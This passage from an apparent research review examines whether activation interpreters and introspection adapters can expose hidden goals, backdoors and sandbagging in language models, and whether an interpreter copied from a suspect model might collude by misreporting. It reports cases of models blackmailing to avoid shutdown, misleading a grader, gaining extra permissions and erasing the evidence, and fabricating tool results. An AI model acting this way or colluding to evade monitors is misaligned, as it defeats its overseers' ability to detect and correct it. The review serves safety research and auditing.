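| Strict, secret-keeping data only | 50,700 | 39 | 37 |
| Strict, half ordinary data (accuracy for three words) | 41,400 | 47 | 44 |

The blind spot is large only in the group with a clear trace. In the other three groups, same-word oracles are 2 to 7 points less accurate than other-word oracles. With strict subjects, the difference sometimes reverses. For example, the "wave" oracle read the strict "wave" model slightly better than the other-word oracles did. The pattern fits the background hypothesis, but the four groups also differ in other ways, and "book" is an exception. Its trace in the first group ranks only about 47,000, yet the same-word oracle was 45 percent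 accurate, compared with 78 percent for other-word oracles.

A more serious difficulty is that the ordinary oracle never named the secret on unrelated questions, even for the subjects with the clearest traces. If the constant signal is too weak to make an oracle say "leaf", it causes little error for training to correct. Many small corrections over a long training run might still add up to a strong effect, but nobody has shown this.

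### Other explanations

Another hypothesis, that an oracle learns never to say the secret word because its training answers never contain it, cannot explain the results in this simple form. All the oracles trained on the same answers, so "leaf" appeared exactly as often in the "leaf" oracle's training answers as in the "moon" oracle's. Those answers also include passages from web pages and chats, where a word like "book" is common.

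In a modified version of this explanation, the oracle may learn that a "leaf" signal in the activations rarely goes with "leaf" in the answer, and so connect the signal to other words. This is close to the background hypothesis, but the two could be distinguished by testing the oracle on the original Qwen as it reads an article on leaves. An oracle that only subtracts a constant should still name "leaf" if the signal is strong enough, while one that has connected the signal to other words should often fail. Bersia and Gaintseva don't report this test, because their comparison of oracles covers only Taboo subjects.

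The subject's secrecy itself may also matter. A Taboo model has to avoid its secret word while it writes, and its activations may contain an instruction to suppress the word, which the oracle learns to follow. The strict models are evidence against this, because they conceal their secrets most closely yet produced the smallest blind spots. But they are also harder for every oracle to read, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

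Researchers could separate the effect of secrecy from that of constant presence by training a model that brings up leaves in every conversation and openly says that it does. If an oracle trained on its activations also stopped naming "leaf", the blind spot would not require secrecy. Without this control, there is no basis for treating the omission as concealment, although Bersia and Gaintseva call their oracles "anti-readers".

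### Secrets that are always active

The experiment covers one model and five single-token secrets, and uses adapters for both subjects and oracles. Bersia and Gaintseva note that real hidden goals and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger) may be more complex. The effect could also change with different training data for the oracle or a different way of injecting activations.

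The strongest results also come from subjects trained only on the secret. The Taboo models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were fine-tuned on data that was 90 percent general chat, to avoid leaving unusually readable traces. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves few or no such traces. A production model that picks up a hidden trait during varied training may therefore cause a much smaller blind spot than the cooperative "leaf" model did.

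If the background hypothesis is right, the risk is greater the more often the model represents its secret. A backdoor that is active only after a rare trigger would seldom appear in the oracle's training activations, so the oracle would have little opportunity to learn to ignore it. A goal that the model represents in every conversation would be present throughout those activations, so the oracle could learn to leave it out of its answers.

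## The argument that a misaligned copy would protect its original

The "leaf" oracle's omission served no purpose, but an interpreter could also omit something deliberately. Suppose a company plans to replace a model, and the model secretly sabotages its successor's tests. An auditor copies the model, trains the copy to describe activations, and gives it activations recorded during the sabotage. If the copy still has the original's goals, it may describe them as ordinary software testing. This would be collusion, and no known experiment has shown an interpreter doing it. There is an argument for expecting it, but most of the evidence for the argument's steps comes from models that were not interpreters.

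A model has a goal, in this argument, if its outputs reliably favor some outcome. The argument needs five things to be true together:

1. The copy keeps the subject's goals while it learns to interpret activations.
2. It can tell when an activation comes from a state that would incriminate the subject.
3. It can misreport those states and describe others truthfully. (Auditors would soon discard an interpreter that was wrong about everything.)
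4. Misreporting serves the goals it has kept.
5. The subject and the copy act alike without communicating, because they reason alike.

The probability that all five hold is a product,

$$P(C_1,\dots,C_5) = \prod_{k=1}^{5} P(C_k \mid C_1,\dots,C_{k-1})$$

where $C_k$ is the condition with number $k$. If every factor were 0.5, the product would be about 3 percent, and if every factor were 0.9, it would be 59 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these factors. They would probably rise together, because a more capable model would be better at recognizing incriminating states, at lying selectively and at working out what its copy will do. A low probability for today's models is therefore little comfort about later ones.

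### The comparison with untrusted monitoring

The central worry in this argument comes from untrusted monitoring, in which developers ask a model they don't trust to judge the outputs of a copy of itself. The model might approve harmful outputs because it has the same goals as the copy.

An interpreter has much less information than such a monitor, which can read the request and the action in a transcript. An NLA's verbalizer gets only a single vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes a verbalizer structurally less able to draw conclusions beyond what the activation plainly encodes. They see this as an advantage over asking the subject a follow-up question, since the subject could combine clues from the whole conversation. The same limit should make it harder for a verbalizer to infer that an activation is incriminating.

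The comparison is closer for an activation oracle that receives the activations for every token, because it can reconstruct much of the text. With an introspection adapter, the suspect model reports on itself, so the argument doesn't depend on a second model.

Researchers also retrain an interpreter for a task that the subject never performed, whereas a monitor can be an unmodified copy. This difference weakens the comparison more if learning the new task disturbs the interpreter's original goals.

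### Whether goals survive interpreter training

The closest evidence comes from attempts to improve Claude's conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more data to about 1 percent. But training on scenarios this close to the test didn't reduce misbehavior on broader audits that the scenarios didn't resemble.

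A much smaller dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. With only 3 million tokens, it improved behavior in the dilemmas just as much, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit. The content of the training evidently mattered more than the amount. Karvonen and colleagues train an activation oracle on a million examples containing about 65 million tokens, over twenty times as many, but these examples teach it to read activations, not how to behave. If the Claude results carry over, this training would leave many of the subject's dispositions in place.

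Earlier training can also determine what later training does. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. By analogy, the same interpreter training could produce an honest interpreter from one checkpoint and a dishonest one from another.

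Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which training on the documents had already encouraged. A harmful goal would have to last through training that rewards accurate descriptions.

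Narrow training sometimes changes a model broadly. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on an equal mix of such advice and ordinary chat, and only one became broadly misaligned. Interpreter training could also disturb a subject's goals unintentionally. The Qwen oracle that discussed censored topics more freely than Qwen may be an example.

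The interpreter's role may also matter. In one test, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model was no longer acting as the character that safety training had given it. An NLA's prompt likewise assigns the verbalizer a new character, "a meticulous AI researcher". In this role, the verbalizer might not pursue a harmful goal tied to the assistant character, but it might also lack the assistant's honesty.

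### Subliminal learning

An interpreter might acquire a subject's traits even if it didn't start from the subject's weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model, for example, to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes names cats, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

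Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on a shared starting point. A simplified version considers a teacher whose trait comes from fine-tuning. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, and let $\delta$ be the small change that gives the teacher its trait. If the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

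$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$ and different outputs to begin with, so the guarantee no longer applies.

In practice, a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small models through number sequences. They counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student, and measured how much the probability rose among those students. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of openly released models, and for transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo.

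| What teacher and student share | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Within the OLMo family, the same-model median was 9.6 points. Models that shared only their initial random weights had a median of 2.1, no higher than the 2.5 for models that shared neither weights nor training data. Sharing a pretrained model seems to matter more than sharing initial random weights.

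This effect has little chance to occur under the original recipe for activation oracles, because most of the training answers come from web pages, chat logs and labels. But the newer recipe of Bauer and colleagues trains on text that the subject model wrote. Suppose an auditor uses this recipe on a suspect model and starts the oracle from an earlier checkpoint of that model to avoid inheriting its goals. The oracle then learns from the outputs of a closely related model, as the student does. Starting from the earlier checkpoint might therefore protect the oracle less than the auditor expects, though no known experiment has tested whether an interpreter picks up a goal in this way.

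It's also unclear whether a goal can transfer this way. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace most of the effect to a single *steering vector*, a direction that changes a model's behavior when researchers add it to the activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Removing that direction from the teacher prevented nearly all the transfer. The preference also failed to transfer for four animals whose vectors couldn't change the original model's stated favorite. One direction might encode a general tendency to deceive, but probably not a plan to sabotage particular tests.

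*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies like the animal in question, so the results can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. If the concept of sabotage had only become more active in an interpreter, it would probably mention sabotage more often rather than conceal it.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using a LoRA adapter, although Tang and colleagues later observed it with full fine-tuning in a small model. It also depended on context. One group of Qwen students named wolves in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt from their training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt. These limits are not reassuring for interpreters, because most activation oracles are LoRA adapters and researchers train and question them with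 much the same prompt format.

A vector from a deceptive state might also make an activation oracle slightly more deceptive while it reads that vector, even if the oracle's own weights contain no harmful goal. The oracle adds the subject's vector to its own residual stream, which is also how researchers steer a model. Blank and colleagues derived a vector from an instruction and added it to a model that had not been given the instruction, and the model showed much of the trait. The effect on an oracle may be negligible, because it receives the vector only at the placeholders and in an early layer. This possibility is also untested.

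### Telling that a state is dangerous

An interpreter can't deliberately hide a state it fails to recognize. Current oracles often fail in this way, as with the rationalized answers in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. Lack of ability explains these failures better than collusion does. But this protection against collusion weakens as the tools improve, because an interpreter must be able to detect a dangerous state to report it.

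The interpreter must also know that the state would count against the subject. A copy could recognize this by drawing on what the subject knows about itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it. A model trained to write insecure code then stated, "The code I write is insecure." Models trained to choose risky options called themselves "bold" and "reckless". The researchers note that such knowledge could help an honest model disclose a problem or a dishonest one hide it.

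This self-knowledge is incomplete. In four of five settings, models with a backdoor were more likely than control models to say that their behavior depended on a trigger. But when asked an open-ended question about the trigger, they couldn't name it unless their training had included some examples in reversed order. A copy might therefore inherit the knowledge that it has a hidden behavior without knowing when the behavior occurs. The models that Betley and colleagues tested also only had to answer questions in text, which is easier than recognizing the same behavior from a vector.

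Successful concealment would require very reliable recognition. If the interpreter recognizes each incriminating activation with probability $r$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it recognizes all $n$ of them is $r^n$. For $r = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, that is about 0.5 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens per transcript when they looked for signs that Claude suspected a test, so 50 readings is realistic. The true chance would be higher, because mistakes on similar activations tend to coincide, and few transcripts would contain 50 incriminating tokens. Concealment might also survive a missed activation, because an auditor used to confabulation might dismiss a single truthful description as another invention.

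### One correction in a million

A million truthful answers might seem enough to train dishonesty out of an interpreter. But training corrects a false report only if the state that provokes it occurs in the training data. If a fraction $p$ of the examples contain the state, then $N$ examples are expected to contain it $Np$ times, and the chance that they never contain it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

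The table applies this to one million examples, roughly the number in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe.

| Frequency of the dangerous state | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |

For a state that occurs once in a million examples, training provides about one correction on average, and more than a third of training runs would provide none.

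Even one correction is an optimistic estimate for an activation oracle, because the example must also include a question about the state and its correct answer. Only about 64,000 of the million examples contain open questions about an assistant's behavior. If only these could expose a false report, the expected number of corrections would fall to 0.064, and the chance of none would rise to 94 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also collect activations only from the original model, so a state that appears only after later fine-tuning would never occur in the examples.

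This calculation doesn't show that an interpreter will lie about rare states. An interpreter without a hidden goal would probably also answer truthfully about states it has never seen, as oracles do with secret words. Rarity matters only if the starting weights already contain a tendency to misreport. Even then, training on common states could weaken that tendency for rare ones too, because the same weights process both.

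Researchers have observed selective failures without any sign of a motive. Bersia and Gaintseva's "leaf" oracle omitted one word but still named others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. There is also some evidence that subjects can deceive deliberately. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found that models instructed to deceive misled white-box audits, which examine a model's internal states.

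Deliberate concealment would be most likely to survive training when the incriminating state is rare. If that state is always active, a learned blind spot is probably more likely.

### Whose interests a false report would serve

A copy can have the same goal as its subject and still have no reason to protect the subject. In the replacement example, the subject may want to stay deployed. The copy would then want to stay deployed as an interpreter, and reporting accurately might be the best way to do that. If the subject instead wants models with its values to remain in use, whichever models they are, the copy has a reason to lie. The argument for collusion therefore depends on the subject having a goal like the second, which isn't about its own deployment.

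The model in Anthropic's auditing test probably had no reason to be loyal to its original. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. An NLA started from it earned reward for descriptions that allowed accurate reconstruction, so pursuing a high score would have meant describing the activations fully. This NLA named the secret, which is some evidence that training in concealment need not carry over to an interpreter, but little evidence of what a copy with a reason to be loyal would do.

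The argument also requires the goal to be in the weights, which the copy shares. In Kutasov and colleagues' account of the blackmail test, models often justified blackmail on the grounds that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing an assigned aim, such as serving American interests. An interpreter has its own prompt, which doesn't assign it that aim. It might detect the aim in the subject's activations, but it could describe the aim without adopting it. Misbehavior that depends on instructions in the subject's prompt is therefore weak evidence that a copy would collude.

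### Acting alike without a message

The sabotage stays secret only if the subject hides it in its replies and the interpreter hides it in its descriptions. Suppose each model conceals it with probability $x$. If their choices are independent, both conceal it with probability $x^2$. If shared reasoning makes them always choose alike, the probability is $x$. For $x = 0.5$, shared reasoning would raise the chance from 25 to 50 percent.

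Two copies could coordinate by each predicting what the other will do. But in studies of self-prediction, models often predicted their own behavior no better than an outsider did, so there is little reason to expect copies to coordinate this way. If a copy can't predict its own choices well, it has little reason to trust its predictions of its original's choices.

But two copies can also make the same choice without predicting anything, because they have similar weights. This is more plausible when they face similar decisions. Here, the subject is responding to a user, while the interpreter has a vector and an instruction to describe it, so the same way of reasoning may lead them to different choices. The interpreter would also need to give an innocent description that agrees with what the subject told the user, and a verbalizer with a single activation can't see what the subject said.

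An interpreter started from a Taboo model might avoid the word "tree" because its weights still make the word unlikely. This inherited habit doesn't require the interpreter to recognize any danger, weigh any interest or expect anything of the subject. Because it needs fewer conditions than collusion, it's the more likely reason for a copy to withhold what its subject withholds.

### An interpreter that earns its reward by describing everything

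Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply to this argument that NLA training rewards a verbalizer for encoding as much of the activation as possible, so it may report honestly even when its subject would have been dishonest. If the sabotage accounts for part of the activation, a description that omits it gives the reconstructor less information, and the verbalizer loses reward.

This addresses one weakness in the training of activation oracles. An omission can lower the verbalizer's reward even if nobody knows that the activation is incriminating or writes the correct answer. Every incriminating activation in the training data can therefore help correct the verbalizer. The reply doesn't help with states that never occur in that data, and it assumes that a truthful description gets a higher reward than a misleading one from which the reconstructor can recover the activation equally well.

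The reply doesn't extend to the other interpreters. Training doesn't penalize an activation oracle for leaving out whatever the question doesn't ask about. Researchers reward an introspection adapter for accurate reports, but only on models whose behaviors they implanted. When an auditor attaches the adapter to a suspect model, the reward has never acted on that model's own tendency to conceal.

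## What copies have reported about models that were hiding something

Researchers have planted secrets in language models to test whether interpreters would reveal them, and the interpreters often did. Some interpreters had never contained the secret, while others had inherited both the secret and the training to conceal it.

### Secrets the interpreter never had

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds of secret. The Taboo models hide a word. Another group of models answer as if the user were a man or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. A model built on Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and follows it without revealing it. They asked the oracle a single question about each secret, as in the "tree" example.

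The oracle named the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. It recovered the hidden instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent, and got the gender right 97 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The earlier methods had to be tuned by hand for each kind of secret. But on one of the three tests, the oracle did worse than simply having the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", which requires no access to activations.

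The hidden instruction is the weakest of these tests because the prompt contains the instruction in coded form. An oracle that reconstructed the prompt could decode the instruction itself, without reading anything the subject had worked out.

NLAs can also reveal secrets they did not inherit. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, verbalizers trained on four original models named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in Taboo versions of those models. On text that was the same for every secret, they named another Taboo model's word at no more than 2.8 percent of positions, so they weren't just listing likely words.

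### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has both the suspect model and the model it was fine-tuned from can run them on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference mostly reflects what the fine-tuning changed. Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to oracles for six models trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. The prompt was only a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about.

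A grader scored the guesses from 1 to 5. The oracles averaged about 2, which means the guesses typically identified the field of the advice but not that it was harmful. An existing technique, the Activation Difference Lens, did equally well. Five of the six models behaved normally outside their field, so there was little more to find.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of audit on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a new oracle and used an NLA trained only on the original model. The last column gives results for an agent that could send the models up to five prompts but saw no activations.

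| Harmful advice about | Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's average was lower partly because the agent mistook recurring labels in the NLA's descriptions for the main finding. The descriptions usually opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the field of advice only in passing.

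The experiment shows that interpreters can detect an unknown change from a harmless prompt. It doesn't show that they can overcome secrecy, because these models gave bad advice to anyone who asked. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the same NLAs to 20 Taboo versions of each of four models, and each version was hiding a word. For most versions, the NLAs' description of the difference named the secret word. However, the NLAs mentioned "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" whatever the secret was.

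The secret word was easiest to read before the user's message began, when the model had processed only formatting and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." So the word was active before anyone asked about it. This fits the idea that a constant signal caused the blind spot in the "leaf" oracle.

Further training on differences helped. When the researchers rewarded the Qwen NLA for naming the secret words of six Taboo models, the share of descriptions that named the secret words of seven other models rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. The NLA seldom named the wrong model's word. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent. Subtraction also requires an original model that lacks the trait, which an auditor of a production model may not have.

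### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

The NLA in Anthropic's auditing test inherited both the suspect model's secret and the training to conceal it. The suspect had been trained on fabricated documents about an invented University of Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The suspect learned to act on 47 of them.

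Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the NLA on nine prompts, including a question about the model's hidden goal and a request for an omelette recipe. They read the activation where the assistant's turn begins. As the NLA trained, its descriptions generally mentioned reward models and their biases more often, and sometimes named the Oxford study. This happened even with prompts unrelated to the biases.

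In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then looked for the cause of the suspect model's odd habits. To win any version of the test, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew these habits matched documented flaws in reward models. Agents that could not see the model's training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools.

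In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases". The NLA mainly helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

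The scoring may slightly favour the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to an earlier set of grading rules, crediting evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued such evidence. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept the rules fixed for all runs.

This is the clearest case of an interpreter revealing a secret despite inheriting training to conceal it. The inherited weights probably helped. A clean interpreter can name "moon" because any language model has learned that word, but ordinary Haiku 3.5 was never trained on the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out information the suspect had already learned.

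It is less certain that the verbalizer read the motive from the activations. An activation that represented only chocolate in an omelette might have prompted it to recall the study. The other main tool in the test, a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data, didn't help the agents, but it also didn't start from the suspect's weights. Comparing the two tools therefore can't show whether the verbalizer did better because it read the activations better or because it remembered more. Applying an NLA that started from ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same suspect could help distinguish these explanations.

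### The layer matters

Differences between layers count against memory as the only explanation. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never used reward-model terms, although they often mentioned individual biases. If a bias in the activations were enough to trigger a verbalizer's memory of the study, these NLAs should have mentioned the study too, assuming they were also initialized from the suspect model. Earlier research had also found the model's representation of reward-model bias near the middle and not in later layers.

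How well other secrets can be read also depends on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did worse on all three kinds of secret when they read activations from 75 percent of the way through the model instead of 50 percent, though they classified ordinary text about equally well from both. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA on layer 24 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. For six Taboo words, including "moon" and "flag", it named the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, which it had never trained on. A standard NLA reads only one layer, so it may fail to mention a secret because that layer held too little information about it.

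### Teaching models to describe themselves

To make most of the models used to train their introspection adapter, Shenoy and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to behave in a certain way, kept the responses in which it did, and fine-tuned a version of Llama on them. Some versions always show a quirk, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation, while others show one only rarely or after a trigger. A group of "sandbaggers" deliberately gets certain questions wrong unless the prompt contains a password.

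In the first stage of training, the researchers attach the same adapter to each version in turn and ask it, for example, whether it has any unusual characteristics. They adjust the adapter $A$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is a correct first-person description of version $i$, and the average runs over versions and questions. The same question has a different correct answer for each version, so the adapter can't succeed by memorizing one answer. It has to make the answer depend on $\Delta_i$, the weights that implant the behaviour.

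A superficial cue might still give a version away. To make this less likely, Shenoy and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into some of the fine-tuning data. For behaviours with a trigger, they added examples in which the wrong trigger produced a normal response.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. The researchers attach the adapter to versions it has not yet trained on, and a judge model scores the resulting reports from 1 to 10. Some pairs combine a report that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least 2 points lower. Others match the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage made correct reports more frequent, probably because it discourages making things up.

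The adapter seems to draw on knowledge that the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 69 percent of a full adapter's performance. Larger models also benefit more. For new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 38 percent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77 percent in one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size.

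### Models trained not to confess

AuditBench is a set of 56 models that tests this method against deliberate secrecy. Each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and has been further trained not to admit it when questioned. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

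Agents with the introspection adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs. The next-best method, which did not look inside the model, reached 53 percent. Activation oracles, the best method that did look inside, reached 44 percent. The adapter's six-point lead is modest, and agents had a generous ten guesses per run. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once.

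These models provide the best evidence that an interpreter can overcome training against disclosure, because the adapter has to answer the questions the model learned to deflect. But the adapter's training also directly counters that deflection, since it consists of hundreds of models openly describing their behavior, including harmful behavior.

The adapter was less successful at finding motives. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on a Llama version of the model that exploits reward-model biases. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned that it was trying to score well with reward models. By contrast, the NLA for Haiku 3.5 revealed the motive but did not help agents find more biases. The adapter may have missed the motive because almost all of its training reports describe a single behaviour, and none explains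 what connects dozens of behaviours.

The adapter's reports were also incomplete for nine models that someone could have corrupted through a company's fine-tuning service. These models comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and otherwise behave normally. Another model condensed the reports into five guesses, one of which was right in 58 percent of runs. The reports mentioned that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but they didn't mention the cipher.

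False reports are the main weakness. The UK AI Security Institute had built two sandbagging models that ten detection methods failed to identify reliably. With an adapter whose training included sandbaggers, these two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of responses. AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, made the same claim in 15.8 percent. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.330}{0.158} \approx 2.1$$

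so one such claim only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The details were usually wrong as well. The models tended to describe passwords and topics like those in the adapter's training data instead of their own behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model to use as a control, and they acknowledge that the adapter may have picked up on some unrelated similarity to the sandbaggers it trained on.

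The adapter also has difficulty with behaviours that were present throughout its training. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours that the models never admitted without an adapter. With the adapter, the models reported them in 22 and 26 percent of responses when the behaviours were implanted after the adapter was trained, but in 8 and 10 percent when every model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour. Bersia and Gaintseva's blind spot study also found that an interpreter did worse with a trait that was present throughout its training. A production model's hidden trait could easily cause the same problem, if developers make all the versions used in training from a model that already has it.

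### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually notice the suspicion only when the model mentions it. In a safety test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description of its activations contained the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

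To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and obtained a description for each. A transcript counted as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. The measured rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

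Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If each description had an independent chance $q$ of a false alarm, the chance for the transcript would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

which is about 5 percent when $q$ is only one in a thousand. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that on everyday text. They could be more common on benchmark questions, because the verbalizer is itself a Claude model and might recognize the style of a benchmark when the subject had not thought about it.

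The researchers therefore changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. Adding a vector for test awareness to its activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where they tried it. The vector results show that the NLA responds to this direction in the activations. The rewritten prompts are weaker evidence, since they would also give a verbalizer fewer clues to guess from.

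On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. The statement is usually a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss it. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. So the NLA can miss a suspicion that the model is putting into words, and a low rate doesn't prove that a model believes a situation is real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rates only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

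Claude didn't say that it suspected it was in a test, but nobody had asked, and nothing suggests that it was trying to hide the suspicion.

### Deception that nobody planted

A few cases from ordinary training come closer to real deception. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of the same model devised a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions of its activations called the removal an attempt to avoid detection.

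Unlike the Taboo models, these models could gain from deceiving a grader. But Anthropic usually starts the NLAs for its frontier models from an earlier checkpoint, so the verbalizers may never have learned the deceptive behavior they exposed.

Bazzani and Mossing also studied a verbalizer that did start from the model that was deceiving the user. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without disclosing it. An NLA started from Qwen3-8B described some of the invented text with phrases such as "mock license records". This suggests that the copy represented the records as fake and disclosed this, although a verbalizer might use the same words for any text that looks like sample data. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

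### Secrets kept from users

The models with planted secrets were trained to withhold them from users in conversation. A verbalizer describes vectors instead of chatting, so the habit of withholding may never be triggered. The NLA for Haiku 3.5 may have disclosed the motive because NLA training removed the habit, or because the habit only ever applied to conversations with users. If the same weights were used as an assistant again, they would still conceal the motive only in the second case.

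None of the models with planted secrets is known to have had a reason or the ability to mislead its interpreter. Their training rewarded them for hiding a word, a bias or a loyalty in conversation, not for producing false descriptions of activations. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of how a copy would behave if it had something to gain from misleading.

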